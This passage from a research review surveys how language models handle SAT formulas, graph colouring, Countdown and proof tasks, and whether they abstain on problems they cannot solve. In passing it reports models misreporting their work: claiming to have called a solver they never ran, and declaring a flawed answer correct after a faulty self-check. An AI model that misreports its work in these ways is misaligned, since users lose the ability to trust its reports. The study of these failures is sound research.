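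*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier round of the restaurant experiments, which compared GPT-4 with five weaker models on formulas of the same small sizes and produced both curves. GPT-4's performance recovered at high density, while that of the other five kept declining. GPT-4 was also the best of the six at identifying unsatisfiable formulas.

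The task matters as well. In a search task, w counts only valid assignments, which become hard to find near the threshold, so accuracy dips there. In a verdict task, a model that always answers "satisfiable" has a w of 100%, so its accuracy falls as density rises and doesn't recover. The formulas also barely overlap in size. Even at density 3.5, a formula with 75 variables has about 262 clauses, more than twice as many as the longest that Hazra and colleagues used.

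The two prompts also differ in how they handle a model that gives up. Hazra and colleagues print a model's reply to a formula with 10 variables and 49 clauses. The model wrote that solving it by hand was "unfeasible" and that the answer could not be determined without software, then returned an empty dictionary. Under the instructions, an empty dictionary meant that no satisfying assignment exists.

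No assignment satisfies this formula. If variable 8 is false, the clauses force 9 to be false, 10 true, 1 false, 3 true and 4 true, which violates "not 4 or 8 or 9". If variable 8 is true, they force 1, 4 and 9 to be false and 3 true, which violates "not 3 or 9 or 4". An automatic grader would therefore count an admitted failure as a correct answer. Nobody has reported how often this happened, but such replies may account for part of the recovery at high density, where nearly every formula is unsatisfiable.

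### Matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues used matched pairs to solve the problem of unequal shares of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. They started with unsatisfiable formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4, where most large random formulas are satisfiable. They then made a small edit to each formula, such as removing a negation, swapping one variable for another or deleting a clause, and used MiniSat to confirm that the result was satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same length and density, so a model can't use either property to tell which one is satisfiable.

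Their score, the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), is the share of pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right. For M pairs,

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i\,b_i$$

where a_i is 1 if the model correctly calls the satisfiable member of pair i satisfiable, b_i is 1 if it correctly calls the other member unsatisfiable, and both are 0 otherwise. A model that answers "satisfiable" every time has an accuracy of 50% and an ADR of 0. A model that flips a coin for each formula also has an accuracy of 50%, but its ADR is 0.25. This second baseline is worth keeping in mind. From 25 variables upward, the models without extended reasoning typically scored below 0.2, worse than coin flips, which is what happens when a model tends to give both members of a pair the same answer.

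GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables. At 50 variables it scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before they timed out. The 0.35 must describe only the pairs that finished, because a model that completes a fifth of its runs can't get both members right in more than about a fifth of all pairs. If timeouts count as failures, the rate is at most 0.07. The sample is also tiny, with at most 14 complete pairs if this extra run used the usual 70. GPT-5's boundary in this set-up therefore lies between 25 and 50 variables, and its exact position depends as much on the time limit as on the model.

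The pairs also show that a problem's form matters. Zhang and colleagues translated their formulas into vertex cover problems, where the task is to choose at most k points of a graph so that every edge has a chosen point at one or both ends. Although each translated problem has a solution exactly when the original formula does, GPT-5's rate at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, which is close to the rate expected from coin flips.

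### The lean towards "satisfiable"

Models also tended to call unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable in several other experiments. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, August 2026) tested five older open models at difficulty levels where each model both succeeded and failed. Llama3-70B was right on 53% of satisfiable formulas but only 16% of unsatisfiable ones, even though the satisfiable formulas were scored more strictly. They required an assignment that passed a check, while the unsatisfiable formulas required only the correct verdict. The model claimed that a solution existed in 80% of its completed answers to unsatisfiable formulas.

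In its written reasoning on the failed attempts, Llama3-70B mostly proposed assignments and checked them instead of deriving contradictions, which may explain the failures. Sourav and Balwani then reran a set of these cases with a prompt that told the model to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions. Accuracy rose from 13% to 85%, which suggests that the model could already solve some of these formulas. But every formula in the set was unsatisfiable, so a prompt that only made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" would also have raised the score. Testing the prompt on satisfiable formulas, or preferably on matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones, would separate the two explanations.

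Models do not always lean toward saying that a solution exists. Zhang and colleagues found that o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the other leading models did. On the preference problems described earlier, the default was "no solution". A model's default answer to a problem that is too hard for it seems to depend on the model, the kind of problem and the wording of the question. In each of these cases, the answer alone does not show that the model has failed.

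### Verdicts and witnesses

A model can also give the right verdict on a satisfiable formula without being able to solve it. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, measured this gap on 2-SAT, the easy version with two literals per clause. They tested seven open models on formulas built to a plan rather than from randomly drawn clauses. In one family of formulas, some variables are free and each of the others must equal a free variable or its opposite, so a solution always exists. On formulas of this kind with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, always answered "satisfiable" but produced a valid assignment only 8.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for 10 clauses.

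Another family contained only unsatisfiable formulas, in which one chain of implications leads from some statement to its opposite and a second chain leads back. Here the same model's verdicts were right 95% of the time at 10 clauses, 57% at 50 and 40% at 100. Llama-3.3-70B made the familiar error of calling unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, and did so for 88.3% of them. On the satisfiable families, its verdicts were right at least 93% of the time, which would rank it among the best of the seven models on those families alone, although its assignments in the first family were almost never valid.

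A benchmark from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SATQuest*, puts verdicts, witnesses and something close to proofs side by side. It has 140 matched pairs with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. As with the ADR, a verdict earns credit only if the model is right about both members of the pair. The search task uses the satisfiable member. A third task takes the unsatisfiable member and asks for a minimal contradictory subset, a group of clauses that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. These are the scores with formulas in mathematical notation, from a single run of each model:

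| Model | Both verdicts right | Valid assignment | Minimal contradictory subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63% | 86% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 76% | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | 76% | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 54% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 32% | 0% |

The first three are reasoning models. The other two do little better on verdicts than the 25% expected from coin flips, yet GPT-4.1 finds a valid assignment more than half the time, which is not trivial. Most models here score higher on search than on verdicts, the reverse of what Es-sebbani and colleagues found. The scoring explains much of this, because a model must give two right answers to get credit for a verdict, and one of them concerns an unsatisfiable formula.

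The last column gives the best evidence of whether "unsatisfiable" was more than a guess. R1 got both verdicts right in 78% of pairs but isolated a contradiction in only 6%. The comparison is a little unfair, because one superfluous clause makes an answer wrong, while a proof doesn't have to be minimal. Still, a correct "unsatisfiable" from these models is poor evidence that they could identify the conflicting clauses. On the most complex instances, Zhao and colleagues also found that models claimed to have called a solver they had never run, or made up shortcuts instead of reasoning in full.

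Presentation also affected scores, though not in the same direction for every model. When Zhao and colleagues turned the clauses into a story about friends and their favourite cookies, R1's verdict score fell from 78% to 41%, while o3-mini's rose from 63% to 79%. Other tests use only stories, such as SATBench (Wei and colleagues, 2025), which turns formulas into puzzles in ordinary language and uses a solver to check the answers. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower when a language model rewrote their clauses as detective, spy or heist fiction than when they used fixed sentence templates. A model may therefore fail such a puzzle because it misreads the clauses before it starts searching for a solution.

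### Graph colouring

Graph colouring shows the same divide between ordinary and reasoning models, on even smaller problems. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) used graphs of 4 to 8 points and two to four colours, and asked each question five times. They rated the difficulty of each colourable graph by how often a simple program could colour it one point at a time without going back. On graphs with 8 points and four colours where the program failed more than half the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B all gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. With the problem stated as plain mathematics, o1-mini was wrong about 16% of the time and R1 about 10.5%.

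R1's error rate was about 3% on graphs of middling difficulty but rose steeply on these graphs, so it still had trouble when it needed to go back and revise a choice. It made almost no errors on graphs that could not be coloured, so at this size it shows no sign of the bias towards answering "satisfiable". The prompt's wording affected the ordinary models more. They tended to do worse, particularly on graphs that could not be coloured, when the prompt told them to colour the graph instead of asking whether it was possible.

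No model was perfect even on graphs with 4 points and two colours, where there are only 16 colourings to try. R1 gave 2 wrong answers out of 315 on the mathematical version. A competence boundary defined by a 50% success rate does not capture such errors, which occur far inside it. Llama 3.1 405B declined to give a definite answer in only about 1.5% of its replies to the mathematical version of the 7-point problems, usually blaming the problem's complexity. No other model ever did this.

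The colouring results for GPT-5 come from a larger test, in which Zhang and colleagues edited standard colouring instances into matched pairs. At size 30, GPT-5 answered 77% of instances correctly but got both members right in only 60% of pairs.

### Newer models, and models with tools

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the sizes above mark where older models failed and probably understate what current ones can do. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. In April 2026, it tested six, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them satisfiability and graph colouring, and counted only fully valid solutions. Across the nine, accuracy was high on simple instances and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%,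 at a point that differed from puzzle to puzzle. Better models may still show this drop, but on harder instances.

Tools make a much larger difference. Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, only to translate each restaurant order into a formula, which they then passed to MiniSat. Accuracy rose to about 100% at every density, including the region where GPT-4 alone had scored about 10%. The translation was easy, because the orders followed a fixed template that a short program could have parsed, but the result shows that even an old model has no competence boundary at 10 variables when it has a solver. Formulas with 75 variables would also pose little difficulty for this combination. To find the boundary of a model that can run code, an experimenter would have to use formulas that are too hard for the solver as well, or remove the solver.

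## Does hardness for a solver predict difficulty for a model?

Random formulas appeal to testers partly because a solver can measure how hard each one is. A tester could run MiniSat once on every formula and check whether a language model's confidence falls as the solver's work rises. This would take far less computation than running the model dozens of times on every formula to find out how often it succeeds, but it works only if the formulas that are hard for solvers are also the ones that models fail.

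### Hardness relative to a solver

A single formula has no hardness of its own. For any one formula, as Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei point out in *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), there is an algorithm that stores the answer and returns it immediately. They therefore define the hardness of an instance I for a solver S as the computing time S needs on a fixed machine. To get closer to hardness in general, they run several solvers and take the fastest:

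$$H(I) = \min_i \,\text{time}(S_i, I)$$

Portfolio hardness counts a formula as easy if any solver in the portfolio solves it quickly, even if another takes very long. The portfolio contains three solvers that use different techniques: MiniSat, CryptoMiniSat (which can reason about parity constraints like those in XORSAT), and a solver with an add-on that exploits symmetries. An optimizer then searched for formulas that would slow down all three. The hardest one it found, with 200 variables, took the portfolio 26 times as long to solve as the hardest formula in a random sample of equal budget. So even a large random sample can miss much harder formulas of about the same size.

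Portfolio hardness still depends on which solvers are in the portfolio, and adding another can lower it but not raise it. It is good evidence of how hard a problem is for known algorithms, but its definition does not involve language models.

### Resolution proofs

To test whether the formulas that are hard for a solver are also hard for a model, an experimenter needs formulas that look alike but take the solver very different amounts of work. Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, provides such formulas.

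Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which infers "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B", where A and B stand for the rest of each clause. A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable applies this rule until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. For example, a formula might consist of the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The first two give "x", the last two give "not x", and those two results give the empty clause. The length of a proof is the number of clauses in it, which is seven in this example.

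*On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Nordström, 2015) surveys how proof complexity relates to solvers that learn clauses. These solvers derive each new clause by resolution, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" amounts to a resolution proof. If even the shortest proof is extremely long, the solvers can't finish quickly, however well they guess.

Pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Each pairing of a pigeon with a hole has its own variable, so four pigeons and three holes need 12 variables and 22 clauses. A person who counts the pigeons and holes sees at once that this is impossible. But resolution has no efficient way to count, and Haken proved in 1985 that its proofs of impossibility grow exponentially with n.

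Tseitin formulas hide a parity contradiction in a graph. Each edge is a variable, each point has a charge of 0 or 1, and the edges that meet at a point must add up to its charge, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. For a triangle with edges a, b and c and charges 1, 0 and 0, the conditions are

$$a + b = 1, \qquad b + c = 0, \qquad a + c = 0$$

Adding all three conditions gives 0 on the left, because every edge appears twice, and 1 on the right. The same argument works for any graph whose charges add up to an odd number. To turn the conditions into a formula, we write each one as clauses. For example, a + b = 1 becomes "a or b" and "not a or not b". A parity condition on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses.

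This is why the shape of the graph matters. When a proof combines all the conditions in one region of the graph, the edges inside the region cancel, which leaves a parity condition on the edges that lead out of it. In a ladder graph, which has two rails joined by rungs, a proof can combine the conditions in order from one end to the other. Only two or three edges ever lead out of the finished part, so four clauses are always enough to express the remaining parity condition.

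An expander is a graph with few edges per point in which every region of up to half the graph has many edges leading out of it, roughly in proportion to the region's size. Partway through the proof the region is large, and if 20 edges lead out of it, the remaining condition takes 2¹⁹ clauses, more than half a million. This only illustrates the difficulty, since a resolution proof needn't proceed region by region, but Urquhart proved in 1987 that every resolution proof for these formulas is exponentially long. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) describes the more general result in terms of treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Proofs are short if treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the graph's size, as it does for ladders, which have treewidth 2 at any length. Proofs are exponentially long if treewidth grows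 in proportion to the graph's size.

All of this concerns resolution. Gaussian elimination quickly solves both the expander and ladder instances, as it does XORSAT, so both should be easy for a portfolio that includes a good parity solver.

### Do models fail where solvers struggle?

Some evidence suggests that problems that are hard for a solver are also hard for models. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. They ran the solver Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged its conflicts, the contradictions that force it to backtrack. Accuracy fell steeply as conflicts rose, and most models struggled above about 20. But size alone could explain this decline, because puzzles with more conflicts also tend to have bigger grids. The number of ways to fill in the grid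 ranges from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10¹⁷ for the largest, and an answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

*SATURN* (2025), which uses satisfiability problems to train models, takes the opposite view. It argues that the peak in difficulty for solvers near the threshold hardly appears in step-by-step trial and checking, so it estimates difficulty from the expected number of solutions instead. This seems to conflict with the dip in accuracy that Hazra and colleagues found near the threshold, at least for small formulas.

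*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested the question more directly by comparing Tseitin formulas on expanders and ladders. All the formulas are unsatisfiable and have at most three literals per clause, and the two kinds have similar clause densities (about 2.67 for expanders and slightly less for ladders). In the solver Glucose, the expander formulas caused on average 3.3 times as many conflicts as the ladder formulas at about 12 variables, and 51 times as many at about 60. The expander formulas were also harder for five other clause-learning solvers.

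Verma gave the same 243 formulas to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, and scored only their verdicts. Besides 60 formulas of each Tseitin kind, the set had 60 random unsatisfiable formulas at density 6, 60 random satisfiable ones at density 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. These are the shares of correct verdicts on the four large groups, next to the median number of conflicts in Glucose at about 24 variables:

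| Formulas | Conflicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseitin, expander | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin, ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Ladders are easier than expanders for Glucose. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 also did better on ladders, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 did worse on them, by 32 points. Across all three models the difference is 1.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were right slightly more often when Glucose had more conflicts (a correlation of 0.15). They did worst, or nearly worst, on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were easier for Glucose than either kind of Tseitin formula.

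The 51-fold difference makes this result look stronger than it is. Verma tested the models only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy approaches its floor on larger ones. Up to about 24 variables, the expanders caused about 3.5 times as many conflicts as the ladders. A model could fail to react to a 3.5-fold difference and still be sensitive to a 51-fold one.

The use of bare verdicts is a bigger problem. Of the nine scores on unsatisfiable formulas in the table, only one is better than a coin flip. Llama 4 got every satisfiable random formula right and every unsatisfiable one wrong, just as a model that always answered "satisfiable" would. Its scores on the two Tseitin kinds may therefore show which formulas prompt it to write "unsatisfiable" rather than which ones it can solve. (Mistral's low score on satisfiable formulas has a different cause: it often gave no verdict,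 which counted as wrong.)

The results also call for caution because Verma worked alone and tested three older models that do not reason at length. The graphs differ in ways a model could notice without search. For example, the corners of a ladder produce two-literal clauses, which make up about a fifth of the formula. Verma also found no consistent link between solver conflicts and the length of the models' replies. Still, the experiment gives researchers good reason to check whether conflicts track difficulty for models before using them as a measure of it.

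There was also little reason to expect a close match, because resolution hardness should predict a model's failures only if the model works roughly like a clause-learning solver. A model that recognized the parity conditions could add up the charges and answer correctly for an expander as easily as for a ladder.

### Changes that a solver would ignore

Renaming a formula's variables and shuffling its clauses doesn't change the length of its shortest resolution proof, since every step of the old proof translates into a step of the new one. Verma took five pigeonhole formulas in their standard layout and made 15 renamed and shuffled versions of each. Llama 3.3 called all five originals unsatisfiable but recognized only 6.7% of the altered versions as unsatisfiable. Its accuracy dropped by at least 87 percentage points for each formula. Llama 4 got all five originals wrong and did hardly any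 better on the altered versions.

The obvious explanation is that Llama 3.3 had seen pigeonhole formulas in training and recognized the layout. If recognition fully explained the result, satisfiable formulas made to look like pigeonhole formulas should also fool the model. It wrongly called only 19% of them unsatisfiable, though that was well above the 2% for random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The experiment had only five base formulas and one strongly affected model, so it can't settle the mechanism. Still, a change that did not alter proof length affected Llama 3.3 far more than the choice between expanders and ladders did.

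Es-sebbani and colleagues found similar effects in 2-SAT, where solver hardness is barely a factor. In their satisfiable families, accuracy fell when they added filler clauses that shared no variables with the rest of the formula. Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in every family and raised it in one. The researchers also joined a 50-clause formula to a copy of itself with new variable names. This was about as hard for the models as 100 different clauses, and their written reasoning rarely showed any sign of detecting the repetition.

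### Structure matters, but not always in the solver's direction

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, seem at first to contradict Verma. They propose using proof complexity to understand why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas, and they report that families of Tseitin formulas with equal numbers of clauses can differ substantially in difficulty for models. They also found that average accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one of the two verdicts.

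Jiang and Cai matched the number of clauses between families, but according to Verma the number of variables, input length and clause length still varied, so any of these could contribute to the differences they found. Verma matched density and maximum clause length, paired formulas of similar size, and checked the order of hardness with six solvers. Jiang and Cai compared whole families and left for later work whether solver measurements predict failure on individual formulas.

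The findings are compatible. Verma's gaps of 20 and −32 points are large differences between Tseitin families with similar surface statistics, which is what Jiang and Cai reported. A formula's structure can greatly affect how hard it is for a model even if longer proofs don't make it harder. Only Verma tested the claim about proof length, and the results for two of the three models leaned in its favor.

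### People and puzzles

Solver measurements may be a poor guide to difficulty for people too. He, Ju and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (2026) with nonograms, grid puzzles in which the numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of its runs of filled cells. They generated 1,000 puzzles on 10 × 10 grids, ranked them by the number of conflicts the solver MiniSat encountered, and chose two from the low end, two from the middle and two from near the top. Sixty-seven students each tried three of the six and rated their difficulty.

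The rank correlation between conflicts and the ratings was exactly zero. With only six puzzles, a correlation would have needed to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The players' comments suggest why conflicts and ratings might differ. Players found puzzles easier when one deduction led to the next, and harder when they had to guess. Practised players combine several constraints in one step, for example to fill a whole row at once. MiniSat had only the basic rules and drew consequences from one clause at a time. He and colleagues suggest that a richer translation of the puzzle into clauses might make the solver work more like the players. If so, solver hardness depends on the encoding as well as on the solver.

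A puzzle's size is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty for a model. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the generators for 15 types of puzzle until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy instances, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. In 7 of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size did not grow from easy to hard. Sudoku grids stayed at 9 × 9 while the number of given digits fell from 41 to 33. In an English cipher task, the hidden text shrank from at least 20 characters to at most 10, but accuracy fell by 52 points because the hard version added a second layer of encryption.

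Their satisfiability puzzles did grow from 9 variables to 14, but 14 variables allow only 16,384 assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. Gemini 3 Flash solved between 15% and 35% of these puzzles, so a model can be well past its competence boundary on problems that take a solver almost no computation.

The difficulty levels carried over to other models fairly well. Choi and colleagues excluded three models that solved almost nothing and tested the remaining 12 on 25 tasks each. In 85% of the 300 model-task combinations, accuracy was lower on the hard instances than on the easy ones. Accuracy was averaged over 100 instances per level, so these results don't show that the same individual puzzles are hard for different models.

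### Choosing a yardstick

Difficulty awareness concerns a model's own chance of success, so a test of it has to compare the model's confidence with its own success rate. Using solver hardness instead can reverse the result. Llama 4 was right about 32 of Verma's 60 expander formulas and only 13 of the 60 ladders. Suppose it had stated 30% confidence on the expanders and 70% on the ladders. Judged by Glucose's conflicts, its awareness would look excellent, but as a predictor of whether its own verdicts were correct, its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.33, clearly worse than chance.

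Population difficulty is better suited to sorting instances into levels and comparing one test with another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, used a refined version called item response theory to analyse how 24 models did on formal proofs. The usual two-parameter form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

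where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because each model has a single ability, two models with the same θ get the same predicted chance on every question. Verma's results show what this can miss. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 each gave 105 correct verdicts on the 240 formulas in the table, yet their scores on expanders were 18% and 53%.

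Population difficulty can also serve as a control in a test of awareness, because a model may have learned only which problems are generally hard. If its confidence predicts other models' failures as accurately as it predicts its own, it shows no knowledge of its particular strengths and weaknesses. To distinguish this self-knowledge from knowledge of general difficulty, the tester needs instances where the model's success differs from the reference group's, such as the competition problem that Qwen3-8B solved and most other models failed.

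Solver hardness is the right measure for questions about solvers. If a model can pass a formula to MiniSat, its success depends largely on MiniSat's running time. Portfolio hardness also helps support the claim that a problem is out of reach for current methods in general, which a model's own failures can't establish. For a model working without tools, solver hardness is at most a hypothesis about which formulas will be difficult, and the tester has to check it against the model's results.

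## Do models decline the problems they cannot solve?

The clearest sign that a model recognizes a problem as beyond its ability would be a refusal to answer. Testing for this requires problems that the particular model fails, so the experimenter has to run the model several times on each one. Guan and colleagues did this with Countdown, the number puzzle in which DeepSeek-R1 presented an expression that equals 0.6 as equal to 0.3.

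### Countdown

Guan and colleagues varied the difficulty by giving models between 3 and 8 numbers. There are 192 ways to write an expression that uses all of 3 numbers and about 280 billion for 8, although many are equivalent. Lacasa and Luque reported in 2012 that Countdown has a threshold like that of random SAT, with the chance of a random target being reachable jumping from near zero to near one as the count of numbers grows. An experimenter could therefore tune Countdown by changing the count of numbers, much as one tunes random SAT by changing clause density, except that extra numbers add solutions while extra clauses remove them. A puzzle with eight numbers usually has a solution, so a model that calls it impossible is usually wrong.

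Five open models tried the puzzles. When the prompt made no mention of refusing, four of them never refused and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so less than 1% of the time, even though Qwen3-8B's error rate passed 65% at eight numbers. Such a prompt gives a model no reason to think that a refusal is welcome, so Guan and colleagues also tried one that encouraged models to admit when a puzzle was beyond them. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then refused some puzzles, but gpt-oss-120b still refused none. (The zeros may depend on the exact wording. Elsewhere Guan and colleagues list refusal rates of 14% for Qwen3-8B and 8% for Qwen3-14B, before any extra training, without stating the prompt. Even there, 65.5% and 78.6% of the replies that failed to solve a puzzle were wrong answers rather than refusals.)

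Most failures, between 57% and 68% depending on the level, were answers that looked valid but contained an error. In one case, a model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. It found

$$\bigl(67 - (8 \times 6 + 12/6)\bigr) + (74-74)\times(88-10)$$

which does equal 17 but uses the 6 twice. The model then checked its work, counted the 6 as used once and pronounced the expression correct. (A valid answer was 88 − 67 − 10 + 6, with (74 − 74) × 8 × 12 added to use up the other numbers.) Another 30% to 40% of failures were endless attempts. Guan and colleagues print one that stops in the middle of a calculation, at the limit of 32,000 tokens.

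To judge the refusals, the researchers sorted Qwen3-32B's behaviour into four groups. They counted a puzzle as within the model's competence if it solved the puzzle in more than half of its attempts.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle within its competence | appropriate | overcautious, 3.4% |
| Puzzle beyond its competence | overconfident, 20% | appropriate |

Overconfidence was about six times as common as excess caution, though the exact ratio depends on the 50% cut-off. A model that solves a puzzle in four of eight attempts falls just short, so all eight answers count as overconfident, including the four correct ones. Under the abstention rule, a 50% cut-off suits a test in which the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer. A larger penalty would call for a higher cut-off, which would class more of the same answers as overconfident. Guan and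 colleagues also don't specify whether the attempts used to classify each puzzle came from the prompt that invited refusals. If they did, each refusal lowered the measured success rate and so made refusing look more appropriate.

Qwen3-32B's refusals matched its ability less closely on harder puzzles, which the averages don't show. On the easiest puzzles, it refused all of those it couldn't solve and none of those it could. The 100% refusal rate probably rests on a handful of puzzles, since the model can solve nearly all the easiest ones. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it couldn't solve and 10% of those it could. Its refusals there were still somewhat informative, because it was about three times as likely to refuse a puzzle it couldn't solve as one it could. But if a refusal counts as low confidence and an answer as high confidence, the two rates for the hardest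 puzzles give an AUROC of only 0.60.

### Missing verdicts on SAT formulas

On SAT formulas, Verma counted any reply without a readable verdict line as an abstention, whether or not the model had declined to answer. By that count, gpt-oss-120b abstained on 189 of 243 formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results. Mistral Large 3 abstained on 71, and the two Llama models abstained on one between them.

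These abstention counts do not show that models recognize difficulty, because they combine replies such as "I cannot determine this" with replies that hit a token limit or gave a verdict in the wrong format. The Countdown attempt that stopped at 32,000 tokens would also have counted as an abstention. gpt-oss-120b refused no Countdown puzzles, even when the prompt encouraged it to. The tasks differ, but its 78% abstention rate here seems much more likely to come from running out of tokens or ignoring a formatting instruction than from declining problems.

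Truncation can also be hard to detect. In a separate experiment on reply length, Verma gave the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra a limit of 16,384 tokens. Of 171 replies, 45 used at least 95% of the limit, but the provider's interface flagged none of them as having reached it.

Mistral gave no verdict on many of the random formulas, but it did not hold back wrong answers in particular. On the satisfiable ones, it gave no verdict on 35 of 60 (58%) and was right on 23 of the 25 it answered. That accuracy could reflect a lean towards "satisfiable" rather than good judgment about when to answer, since Mistral was right on only one of the 60 unsatisfiable random formulas. Only 36 of its missing verdicts fell outside the satisfiable group, so it must have given wrong verdicts on at least 23 of the 60 unsatisfiable formulas. Across both kinds of random formula, at most about half of the verdicts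 it gave were right.

### Giving up in words

Explicit statements are better evidence but rarer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked 24 models for formal proofs of 300 statements in propositional logic, including some built from Tseitin and pigeonhole formulas. OpenAI's o3 proved 22% of them. On one problem it returned an empty proof with the note "Proof deliberately omitted: problem too complex to resolve within given constraints". The automatic checker recorded this as a syntax error because an empty proof doesn't parse. Arkoudas and Batzoglou noticed only because o3 had more than three times as many syntax errors as logical ones, which is odd for a strong model. From a quick inspection rather than a count, they judged that o3 gave up this way more often than any other model, though nothing in the task rewarded it for doing so.

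GPT-5.2 gave a different kind of reply that was also classed as a "syntax error." It claimed that the statement in one problem did not follow from its premises and listed an assignment of values as a counterexample, but the statement did follow. A grader who treated all empty proofs alike would give GPT-5.2 as much credit for restraint as o3, which had admitted that it had failed.

Even o3's admissions were not entirely accurate. It said another problem needed several hundred lines of proof, but Gemini 3.1 proved it in fewer than 50 steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this as a sign that o3 often can't distinguish a problem that is hard for it from one that is hard for anybody. For deciding whether to hand the problem to something else, the useful judgment is that the problem is hard for o3, and o3 was right about that if it could not have found the short proof.

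In a different task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou hid parts of correct proofs and asked models to fill in the gaps. The prompt told models to return an empty answer if they believed the proof could not be completed. GPT-4o did so on 222 of the 300 proofs, all of which could be completed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou interpret the empty answers as uncertainty. That seems likely, since GPT-4o completed only about 15 of the 78 proofs it attempted. But the prompt offered no separate way to admit failure, so under its rules each empty answer was a false claim that the proof could not be completed. In the 3-SAT experiments of Hazra and colleagues, giving up by returning an empty dictionary also looked like a claim of impossibility.

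### Questions that nobody can answer

Much of the research on abstention uses questions that have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

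Training models to reason made them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the other was s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the fields that reasoning training targets. When s1.1's reasoning budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happens because training rewards definite correct answers. An instruction describing when to abstain made both kinds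 of model abstain more often.

These results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and a small model that was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample graded the responses. A larger problem is that unanswerable questions test a different ability. Every model should abstain on the dog's dose, because the right reply depends only on the question. A random formula always has an answer, so whether a model should abstain depends on what that model can solve. As models improve, they should abstain on fewer formulas but on the same AbstentionBench questions. Removing three clauses from a random formula doesn't make it unanswerable, because the result is another random formula.

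The effect of training may carry over from questions that omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight, to problems that exceed the model's skill. Rewarding only correct answers discourages "I don't know" in both cases. AbstentionBench makes this plausible for hard problems but does not test it.

### Is it the prompt or the model's confidence?

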